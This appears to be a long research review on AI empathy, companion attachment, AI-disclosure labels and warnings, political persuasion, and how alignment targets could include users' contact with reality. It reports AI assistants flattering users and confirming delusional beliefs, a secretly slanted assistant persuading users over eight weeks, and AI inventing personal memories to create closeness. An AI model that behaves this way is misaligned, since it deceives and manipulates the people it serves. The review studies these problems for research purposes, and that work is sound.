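People chose the human more often in every study but rated the AI's messages higher. The last column shows empathy ratings, except in the first study, where it combines six ratings, such as feeling comforted and cared for. In the later studies, AI also made people feel more heard.

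The preference for humans was modest. In the first study, people picked the human deck 11 or 12 times out of 20 on average, and a quarter picked AI most of the time. Curiosity may have pulled the figures towards 50%, since people given two decks and 20 turns will probably try both.

AI led in the first two studies partly because the human messages were weak. Each research assistant in the first study had to write 40 messages of sympathy to imaginary people, and few people would do their best work on the fortieth. When the human writers were carefully selected, AI's lead shrank to about a fifth of a point. AI's messages also didn't consistently seem more authentic than those of good human writers, or make people feel more connected to the sender.

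Another weakness of the ratings is that people rated only the messages they had chosen. Suppose a man picks AI when he wants reassurance about a medical test and a human when he is grieving. He is easier to comfort in the first case, so AI will get higher ratings even if its messages are no better. Randomly overriding some choices would show how much this affects the ratings.

Participants gave higher ratings to messages that seemed to have taken more effort, but they thought AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been judging how much work each message would have taken a person. This result complicates the idea that people value human empathy for the effort it takes.

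### A value or a mistaken forecast

People might choose the human deck because they wrongly expect its messages to be more comforting. Or they might know that AI writes better and still want to hear from a person. Trying AI should lead them to switch to it only if the first explanation is right.

In the first three studies, people saw replies from both decks and could learn from them. In the fourth, they made all six choices before seeing any reply. If seeing replies corrected a mistaken forecast, people should have chosen the human less often in the first three studies than in the fourth. They didn't, but the studies also differed in other ways, and readers can't tell from the published averages whether anyone's choices changed between the first card and the last.

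*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because its experiment separated what people chose from what they received. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so many people didn't get the kind they wanted. Everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or a person. The pairs chatted by text for five minutes, and the researchers analysed 944 people's ratings of the conversations.

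Many of the participants' predictions were wrong. People who talked to AI found it gave more emotional support than they had expected, whichever partner they had chosen. Those who asked for a human and got one received less support than they had expected, but people also found human partners less judgmental than they had feared.

Of those who had talked to AI, 70.1% chose it for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Even people who had first asked for a human were more likely to choose AI after trying it. So the preference for human comforters that Wenger and colleagues found is probably partly due to people wrongly predicting what talking to AI would be like.

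Mistaken forecasts don't explain everything, though. People who had asked for AI rated it higher on empathy and enjoyment than other people rated their human partners. People who had wanted a human but got AI did not, although an automated check found no difference in the empathy of the AI's messages to the two groups. If only the words counted, people's original preference should have made less difference. Some of those who had wanted a human may dislike AI, but many may have wanted a listener who could feel something.

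In three samples, between 63% and 76% of Shi and colleagues' participants chose to talk with AI rather than a human stranger. This also complicates the claim, repeated in the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, that people still prefer human empathy. Participants were offered a live conversation rather than a single message, and those who chose AI thought it much less judgmental than a human. In another survey by the same researchers, which didn't specify that the human would be a stranger, more people preferred a human for personal matters.

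If someone is ashamed of what she has to say, her comfort may depend on believing that no human is there. She therefore has a strong reason to want an honest label saying whether she is talking to an AI. If a company secretly passed her messages to a human employee, she would lose the privacy she chose AI for, even if she never found out.

### Feeling close to a student who doesn't exist

Unlike a kind message, a relationship involves each side learning about the other. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied the first stage of a relationship. Each of 492 students at German universities answered a series of questions and read a partner's answers to the same questions. Some pairs kept to small talk, while others answered more personal questions, such as one about their most treasured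 memory.

The partner's answers came either from real people or from AI, which had invented six 25-year-old students and answered on their behalf. The researchers had collected all the answers in advance, though the participants thought the exchange was live. Afterwards participants rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles. The paper's averages imply roughly these scores for the personal conversations:

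| | Told the partner was a person | Told the partner was AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person's answers | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| AI's answers | 4.5 | 3.7 |

AI created more closeness than real people did when participants thought it was human. With the AI label, AI's answers and people's answers created about the same closeness. According to the paper's subtitle, AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the statistical test of whether the label changed AI's advantage was inconclusive. With truthful labels, the gap between people and AI was only about 0.1 points, similar to what Yin and colleagues found for feeling heard.

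AI probably did better when it was labelled as human because its answers contained more about feelings, relationships and the self. Participants felt closer to partners who revealed more, and they revealed more themselves when AI was answering. But the treasured memories AI described were invented. A participant who told a sad story in return for one misjudged the exchange, because she took a risk that her partner didn't.

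The false biographies may also have made the AI label more damaging. Participants who knew they were dealing with AI still read about its name, age and university course, which they could recognise as fiction. The experiment did not include an AI partner that spoke only about what it really was, which might have created less closeness by revealing less, or more by not pretending.

Even so, closeness rose by about one point during the conversation among people who thought their partner was AI, compared with 1.2 points among those who thought it was human. People also wrote shorter answers to a partner they thought was AI, about 182 words in total instead of 198, so they may have felt less close partly because they put less into the conversation.

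The researchers told participants the truth by email two weeks after data collection ended. They could have asked those who had felt close to an invented student whether they were glad to know. The answers would have been more relevant to the value of knowing than the closeness ratings, though by then some participants would barely have remembered the conversation.

### Becoming attached while knowing

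People who use companions like Tom's usually understand what they are. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants thought chatbots were programmed to imitate empathy. One said that AI "can mimic empathy, but it can't actually have empathy for someone else". But they didn't dismiss everything chatbots offered. They judged what a chatbot expressed separately from what might be going on inside it, and most thought the real differences from human empathy were in sharing feelings and caring.

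Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again a month later. Participants knew they were talking to AI, and in some of the questionnaires the researchers asked whether they saw it as a tool or a friend.

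The researchers varied how much the AI behaved like someone seeking a relationship by adding an adjustable pattern of numbers, known as a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. At one end of the scale the model was formal and distant, and at the other it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. Half the participants discussed personal matters and half discussed British politics.

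In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was four points. People also felt less understood by the AI as the month went on. Yet they became sadder about the conversations ending, and more so with the warm versions. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and the warmest version put some people off.

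Participants' behavior also showed attachment. On the last day, the researchers told them that the servers would be shut down and let them leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Staying took time and earned no extra money, but 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, although the researchers hadn't assigned people to these two groups at random.

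Some of the sadness may have been about the end of a paid study that 93% of participants enjoyed. That can't explain the difference between the warm and cold versions, because everyone received the same pay. Some people may have stayed for the goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, but those who stayed had also reported much more sadness than those who didn't (66 points versus 36).

For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, a pattern the researchers regard as an early sign of dependency. This classification uses only the direction of each change, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed. Comparing groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. The difference was one more person for every 11 when those who discussed personal matters with a warm version were compared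 with those who discussed politics with a cold one.

### Whether the company does people good

Attachment would be less worrying if it came with lasting benefits. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. The warm versions slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but had made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health by the end of the month. People who had discussed their personal lives ended up with marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

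These results show that warmth added no lasting benefit, not that talking to AI is useless. The cold versions were also AI, and no group spent the month talking to people. The researchers also chose each participant's AI partner, whereas Tom picked his own, and Shi and colleagues found that people got more from AI when they had asked for it. Most of the British participants were probably also less lonely than Tom is.

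Surveys of existing users have trouble separating cause from effect. Zhao describes earlier work in which people who were more involved with companions on the platform Character.AI tended to have lower well-being. Companions may harm people, but unhappy people may also be more likely to look for one. A user can also sincerely say that his companion makes him feel less alone tonight and still be just as lonely at the end of the year, so how much users like a companion isn't a reliable measure of their well-being.

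Using AI can also change what people want. In a 28-day trial run with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those assigned personal topics became more inclined to discuss them with AI and less inclined to discuss them with people. Other topics didn't have this effect. The participants knew throughout that they were using ChatGPT.

These participants might therefore give different answers about their reflective preferences before and after the month. The later answers would be better informed, because participants would know what AI support is like, but their wish for human company may also have weakened through lack of practice. Asking them again after a month of regular conversations with a friend would help separate what they had learned from what they had got used to.

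### Reminding people that nobody is there

Lawmakers have begun to require companions to tell users that they are AI. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to tell users at the start of a conversation that they aren't communicating with a human, though the services need not do so more than once a day. If the conversation continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake a companion for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the companion is AI and that they should take a break.

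A notice that a chatbot is an AI clearly helps someone who has been misled. But the interviewed chatbot users already knew this, and Kirk and colleagues' participants became attached while knowing it. Those participants' conversations were also too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. If a few minutes a day are enough to create attachment, a rule aimed at very long sessions will miss much of it.

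Knowing that a companion is AI also doesn't determine what a person believes about AI. After a month, participants who had used the warm versions rated AI as seeming 11 points more conscious, on a 100-point scale, than those who had used the cold versions. They also became about five points more inclined to believe that it really was conscious, though most still thought it wasn't. A notice saying "You are talking to an AI" would correct neither belief. Telling Tom that the companion doesn't wait for him or miss him between conversations would address his likely mistake more directly, but that claim is more open to dispute.

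Reminders could also hurt. The labels in Rubin and colleagues' experiments made the same words less comforting, and a notice might make an AI companion's words less comforting to Tom on the anniversary of his wife's death, or it might prompt him to ring his sister. The experiments can't show which is more likely, because they tested a single label on a message, not repeated notices to someone who already knows he is talking to an AI.

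Researchers could test the effects of reminders by randomly assigning existing companion users to receive a notice that their companion is an AI once, every day, or every three hours, then comparing their distress, loneliness and time spent with other people over several months. They could also let users turn the reminders off. Users who did so might be avoiding a painful truth or might be tired of reading something they already knew, so the researchers would have to ask them what they believed about their companion.

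Developers can also change how a companion behaves. In Kirk's trial, every participant knew the partner was AI, but the warm versions produced more attachment than the cold ones. Participants also came to like the cold versions more over the month. A company worried about dependency could therefore make its companion a little less warm, which would affect even users who never read a notice.

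## What disclosure does and does not do when assistants shape beliefs

Most people who ask an assistant about politics, money or a family quarrel know, as Tom does, that they are talking to an AI. Researchers have tested whether knowing this makes people harder to mislead, which is a separate question from whether it makes the conversation less comforting. They have tested it mainly in politics, where they can measure people's opinions before and after giving them an argument.

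### Labels on political arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved participants' views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

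About 92% of people who saw a label believed it. Yet the views of those who saw the AI label shifted only about one point less than the views of those who saw the human label, and 0.1 points more than the views of those who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

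This is fairly good evidence against a large protective effect. The results are compatible with the AI label reducing the shift by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, which is less than a fifth of the shift. But the word "expert" may have hidden a larger effect, since respect for expertise could have cancelled out distrust of AI. The answers date from 2024, and the researchers chose policies on which few people have firm opinions. They also corrected the messages' factual errors by hand, so suspicious readers had few errors to notice. Older participants did find messages about three points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one.

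A sound argument for paying student athletes is just as sound if AI wrote it, so a reader may be right to ignore the label. But people can trust AI too much even when they know the advice came from it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Hardly anyone declined when the advice was available. People with the advice answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, and were nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made them more cautious, but still much less cautious than people without AI.

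People also don't always notice that advice has swayed them. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86% of participants in one experiment followed the advice of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision.

### Warnings about what the AI is trying to do

A label that only identifies AI does not tell people what the AI is being used for. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that developers and others can prompt AI systems to persuade or manipulate, and that such systems may emphasise one side of an issue. The 3,208 American participants talked to a model instructed to change their minds about housing or one of fifteen other political questions. Without the warning, people's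 answers moved about 8 points out of 100 in the model's direction. The warning cut this by 48%. Also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference.

The warning was accurate for every conversation in those experiments. If an ordinary assistant carried the same warning, it would be accurate for far fewer conversations, and people might resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

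DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a related warning does make AI less persuasive. They asked ChatGPT to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their own party. Those who read the strongest version of this message changed their minds 28% less than those who read no warning, and wrote longer, more argumentative replies. Among people who had held the mistaken belief strongly, 22% gave it up entirely after the warning, compared with 34% without one.

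The strongest version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read about his donation to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read about his gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The facts were true, but the researchers chose those most likely to alienate each side. A company could also choose true facts that make it look impartial, so a disclosure of interests can mislead by what it leaves out.

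Taken together, these two experiments suggest that a warning on every conversation would often do more harm than good. Suppose that misleading conversations push people's beliefs away from the truth as far as accurate ones pull them towards it. Suppose also that a warning weakens the misleading ones by 48% and the accurate ones by 28%. If a share *p* of conversations are misleading, the warning improves beliefs overall only when

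*0.48 × p > 0.28 × (1 − p)*

which means that *p* must be more than 0.28 ÷ 0.76, or about 37%. The two experiments used different warnings and topics, so this is only a rough guide. But an assistant that misled people in over a third of conversations would need more than a warning. A notice that appears only when somebody really has told the assistant to persuade would avoid most of the cost.

Warnings may also fail where people don't feel that the AI is arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

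Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also found that biased AI suggestions shifted people's views. Their two experiments involved 2,582 people, most of whom were unaware of the bias. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Some participants received a warning beforehand or an explanation afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, which surprised the team, according to lead researcher Sterling Williams-Ceci in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

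One possible reason is that a forewarned person can argue back in a chat, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did. Someone who accepts a writing assistant's suggested phrase has nobody to argue with, because she has written the argument herself. To test this guess, researchers would have to put the same warning on both a chat and a writing assistant.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants used the AI once or twice, in a survey. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined what would happen if a company secretly slanted an assistant that people used every day. They built such an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states.

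After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants used an unaltered version for the next eight weeks. Some of them then had a single conversation about basic income with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

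| | Eight covert weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Estimated shift in a vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert campaign was weak partly because the assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never encountered the subject. This happened even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to give the assistant more chances to raise it.

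The rarity of the arguments only partly explains why the covert effect was small. Among people who did receive them, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the shift from the open conversation. Timing also favored the open conversation, because the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. But even when the last opportunity to raise the subject with a participant came within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was less than a third of the open conversation's.

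Everyone in the experiment knew that the assistant was an AI, so a label saying so would have given them no new information. They didn't know what it had been instructed to do. People with the slanted version were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to go on using it. But they trusted their assistant about as much as other participants did, and used it about as often.

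The open conversation was much easier to recognise as persuasion, yet it changed far more minds. Recognising persuasion is therefore not enough to stop it, although Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that a warning beforehand would have reduced its effect.

A determined company might shift beliefs more than these researchers did. It could slant many subjects at once, train a model to be more persuasive, or feed it biased sources. On the other hand, the researchers chose an issue on which people seldom have fixed opinions, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive messages.

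### False beliefs that users approve of

A company that slants an assistant has to hide an instruction from its users, but an assistant can also distort people's beliefs by giving them what they openly ask for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such distortion in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns.

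In their terms, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows whether any of this has happened. The researchers therefore mostly measured potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to such an outcome. They graded the potential for distorted beliefs, which they call reality distortion, on four levels:

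| Level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information |

Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

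These rates depend on the AI classifier's accuracy. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe counts as a success. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

The assistant seldom invented things outright. More often it agreed with what the user already believed, or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. The most common subject was what someone else thought or felt. If Ruth asks whether her brother resents her, the assistant has only her account to go on. In the worst cases, it told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Users typically asked for validation, got it and built further beliefs on it.

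The researchers analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs got a larger share of thumbs-up than rated conversations did overall. The same was true for value judgments and for actions.

In conversations where distortion seemed to have actually occurred, approval was again above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had made judgments or taken actions that didn't fit their values. One possible explanation is that people approve of distortion until they discover it.

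But much of the contrast may come from how the researchers identified these cases. They often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, as when someone who had sent a message drafted by Claude wrote "it wasn't me". People who regret following advice will rate it badly. Signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users.

The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Still, they show that a thumbs-up is a poor sign that a conversation left someone with accurate beliefs.

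### What a preference model rewards

Developers use people's approval of answers to train future assistants. They train a preference model to predict which answers people would prefer, then reward the assistant for answers the model scores highly. If people prefer flattery, the model may learn to give flattering answers higher scores.

Sharma and colleagues tested one such preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to get an assistant to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by presenting a claim for it to confirm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model picked the answer it scored highest from increasingly large sets of these answers. A model that favoured distorting answers would have picked them more often as the sets grew, while one that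 penalised them would have picked them less often.

The preference model didn't push the assistant strongly towards distortion or away from it, although users' ratings might have suggested a strong push towards it. It sometimes chose a distorting answer when a better one was available. The result is approximate because the AI grader sometimes treated similar answers differently. Developers also use other training methods, so this experiment can't show how the finished assistant will behave.

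### Whether people want to defer

Sharma and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for the high approval ratings, "a robust human desire to defer". They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and some adults willingly accept another's authority. Ruth, worn out by caring for her mother, might be glad to let an assistant draft a difficult email, and still be glad after thinking it over.

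This reading suits people who ask what they should do and then do it. It suits the typical case of reality distortion less well, because there the user already holds a belief and the assistant defers to it. A person who defers to an adviser usually assumes the adviser would tell her if she were wrong. She can't sensibly decide to rely on an assistant in this way unless she knows how readily it agrees with her.

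*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments that give a clearer idea of what people like about such assistants. In one experiment, 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of the same model. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

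In a longer experiment, 1,364 people either used no AI or had 12 conversations with one of these versions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which people might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. By the end, people with the affirming version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as their friends and family.

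They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. These effects are small, and nobody knows whether they would grow over a year. But a user would have trouble noticing them, because each conversation felt good and any downside appeared outside it.

People can feel understood by someone who disagrees with them about the facts. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that nine AI models generally offered more emotional validation when given descriptions of imaginary users. When giving personal advice, the models also became more willing to question how the user had framed the problem, so a model can become warmer and franker at once, at least in some settings. In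 debates, however, they gave up their own positions more easily.

Ibrahim and colleagues' participants didn't know that one version had instructions to agree with them. In a follow-up, researchers could describe each version honestly before people choose, for example by stating that one will usually take the user's side. If most people still chose that version, and chose it again after seeing how its advice had turned out, that would be much better evidence that people prefer affirmation on reflection.

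But an informed choice wouldn't necessarily protect them. The title of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* indicates that people can see a flattering assistant differently after a warning and still be swayed by it.

### Three things an assistant can disclose

An assistant can disclose that it is an AI, what it selected or left out, and what instructions and interests guide it. Gallegos and colleagues tested only the first kind of disclosure. The warnings about persuasion and party bias come closer to disclosing instructions and interests, but most described what AI systems in general may do or what one company's loyalties might be. Only some of Orchinik and Rand's participants learned what instruction their own model was following.

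Researchers have studied omissions least. The nearest test is the Facebook study in which Eslami and colleagues showed people the posts their feeds had hidden, but it didn't test an assistant. An assistant can't list everything it left out, so it has to pick the omissions that matter. When Ruth asks about the quarrel with her brother, it could point out that it has heard only her side and add the best reason he might give for his behaviour. That would take two sentences and would address the kind of question on which Claude most often risked misleading people.

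Legal rules concentrate on the first kind of disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a notice that the user is dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The notice needn't mention what the assistant left out or what a company has told it to promote. Velez and colleagues' covert assistant could therefore have carried an accurate notice throughout the eight weeks.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. By default, it should volunteer information the user would want, although other considerations, including a business's legitimate reasons, can outweigh this. It may keep a business's instructions confidential, but it may not lie about them. The constitution also treats any influence that Claude would be unwilling to disclose as a sign that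 something has gone wrong.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Honesty and transparency is now one of its five values. The others are human agency, care, harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value and to treat people's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what they value.

The Claude conversations show why the word "ordinarily" is needed. Many of the users whose beliefs were most at risk had asked for the confirmation they received. An assistant that assumed people value only what they request would keep confirming those beliefs. To be honest with such users, it has to tell them something they didn't ask to hear.

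These documents state what developers intend, but a model may not behave that way. Velez and colleagues ran their platform on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, which they chose partly because both were good at taking opportunities to argue about basic income. Anthropic says it opposes hidden influence, but the researchers were still able to use a Claude model for covert persuasion, in a study that participants had agreed to join.

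Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could look for slant in an assistant, since it has to show in the answers. They would ask the assistant the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers had become more political. This could expose an instruction the company had hidden from users. It would be less likely to catch flattery, which depends on what the user already thinks. To find flattery, auditors would have to pose as people with opinions, including mistaken ones, and see whether the assistant corrected the mistakes.

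## Whether contact with reality should be a separate value in alignment targets

An auditor can't call an assistant too flattering until somebody decides how accurate it should be with its users. Developers face that decision when they choose an alignment target, the aims and limits they try to make an AI system follow. Anthropic and OpenAI already include honesty in theirs. Unlike honesty, which concerns what an assistant says, contact with reality concerns how a person's life goes. An assistant could be honest in every sentence and still leave someone with a lopsided picture of the world and fewer friends.

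Suppose Tom asks his AI companion to speak as his late wife every evening and never break character. He knows he is talking to an AI, and he says this is the best hour of his day. Four views about alignment targets differ on what the companion should do.

| View | What goes into the target | What the companion does |
|---|---|---|
| Separate value | Contact with reality, alongside Tom's satisfaction | Weighs his comfort against what he may be losing, and may suggest that he ring his sister |
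| Reflective preferences | What Tom would want after learning the facts and thinking it over | Plays the part only if that better-informed Tom would approve |
| Waivable limit | A rule against weakening people's contact with reality unless they agree to it | Explains the risks, then plays the part if he still wants it |
| Honesty rules | Limits on what the assistant itself says | Plays the part, since both know it is a performance, but answers truthfully if he sincerely asks |

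### The fragility argument

The boldest argument for including contact with reality in the alignment target comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Value is Fragile*, he argues that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thinks leaving out a single value could ruin it, though not every omission would. One of his examples is a mind that lacks boredom and replays one excellent experience forever. Another pursues nearly all the feelings people enjoy, but without the idea that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.

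An invented example shows how a small omission could do so much damage. A system has 1,000 units of resources and values only the feeling of discovery, not discovery itself. Helping someone make a real discovery takes 100 units, and producing a convincing feeling of discovery takes 1. While the system can't produce the feeling directly, it has to help people discover things, so it behaves well. Once it can, it produces 1,000 feelings and no discoveries. Valuing the feeling leads to the same behaviour as valuing discovery only while the system has few options. Carlsmith discusses this problem in *An even deeper atheism* under the name "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people optimise for it.

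Whether a future with pleasure but no contact with reality is worth almost nothing depends on how values combine. If such a future has 10 units of pleasure, it is worth 10 if we add the two values and 0 if we multiply them. Yudkowsky's verdict is closer to multiplication. For many people, the survey answers about Boris fit addition better, since those who chose the machine for him probably didn't think a life in it was worthless.

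Carlsmith notes that several of his friends endorse experience machines. If they would still do so on reflection, the fragility argument puts them in the same category as an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, the usual example of a worthless goal. We could hope that everyone's values would converge after enough thought, but he calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without that hypothesis, the argument could put anyone whose values differ slightly from ours in the same category, including our future selves.

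Carlsmith also thinks that much of the danger depends on assuming that one agent has total power. People with different values already live together, partly because no one person's values control everything. He still thinks values matter when power is shared, because a world divided among many indifferent AI systems could be terrible for people.

The fragility argument applies only weakly to Tom's companion, which doesn't control the future. But a developer that trains an assistant hard for approval faces a smaller version of the same problem, because making people feel well informed can be easier than informing them. The argument implies that the target has to include contact with reality, but it doesn't favour a separate value over reflective preferences, because an accurate account of what people want on reflection would include contact with reality for everyone who cares about it.

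### Adding accuracy to the score

A stronger reason for naming accuracy separately is that users' approval is a poor guide to it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people say they want accurate AI but tend to reward answers that fit what they already believe. The simplest correction is to add accuracy to the score that the developer trains the assistant to maximise:

*score = satisfaction + w × accuracy*

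Here *w* is the weight the developer gives to accuracy. Suppose Ruth asks again whether she was unfair to her brother. The table includes a comforting answer that takes her side, an honest one that points out what she may have overlooked, and one that tells her most of the truth but softens the part she would like least. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 10 and accuracy from 0 to 1. All the scores are invented.

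| Answer | Satisfaction | Accuracy | Score if *w* = 4 | Score if *w* = 6 | Score if *w* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 9 | 0.3 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| Honest | 6 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Softened | 8 | 0.7 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 16.4 |

The honest answer scores 3 points lower on satisfaction than the comforting one and 0.6 higher on accuracy, so it wins only when the weight on accuracy, *w*, is above 5 (0.6 × *w* > 3). A developer who compared just those two answers might set the weight at 6. But at 6 the softened answer beats both, and the honest one doesn't overtake it until the weight exceeds 10. An assistant that is good at finding pleasing answers will look for small inaccuracies that increase satisfaction a lot.

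Raising the weight further, to 12, causes a different problem. A pedantic answer that lists every uncertainty, with a satisfaction of 5.5 and an accuracy of 0.95, then scores 16.9 and beats the honest one. Ruth would get a slightly more accurate answer that she is less likely to finish reading.

Kazeev and Phan would keep accuracy and honesty out of the sum. They make competence the aim, and treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how a system may pursue it. One reason is flattery. Another is that a system that developers reward for good outcomes would learn that overconfident patients stick to their treatment and that exaggerated encouragement gets people through marathon training. It would then start lying to users for their own good. A sufficiently beneficial lie will outweigh honesty if honesty is only one term in a sum. Treating honesty as a limit prevents this and leaves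 the assistant as free as an honest doctor, who can choose what to emphasise and when to say it but can't make things up.

### A rule that error must not grow

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit on what happens to the user's beliefs, not on the accuracy of each answer. They start from the fact that people's preferences depend partly on what they believe. A system that distorts someone's beliefs can therefore change what she wants and then satisfy her new wants. Their rule covers every belief that influences a person's preferences:

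*expected error after the interaction ≤ error before it*

Suppose Ruth is angry because her brother missed their mother's hospital appointment, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that he knew the date. The assistant has heard only her account, so it should put the chance at 50%. We can measure her error with the Brier score, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest. It is the squared difference between her probability and the truth (1 if he knew, 0 if he didn't).

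| Ruth's probability that he knew | Error if he knew | Error if he didn't | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, before she asks | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.9, after the assistant takes her side | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 0.5, after it says it has heard only one side | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

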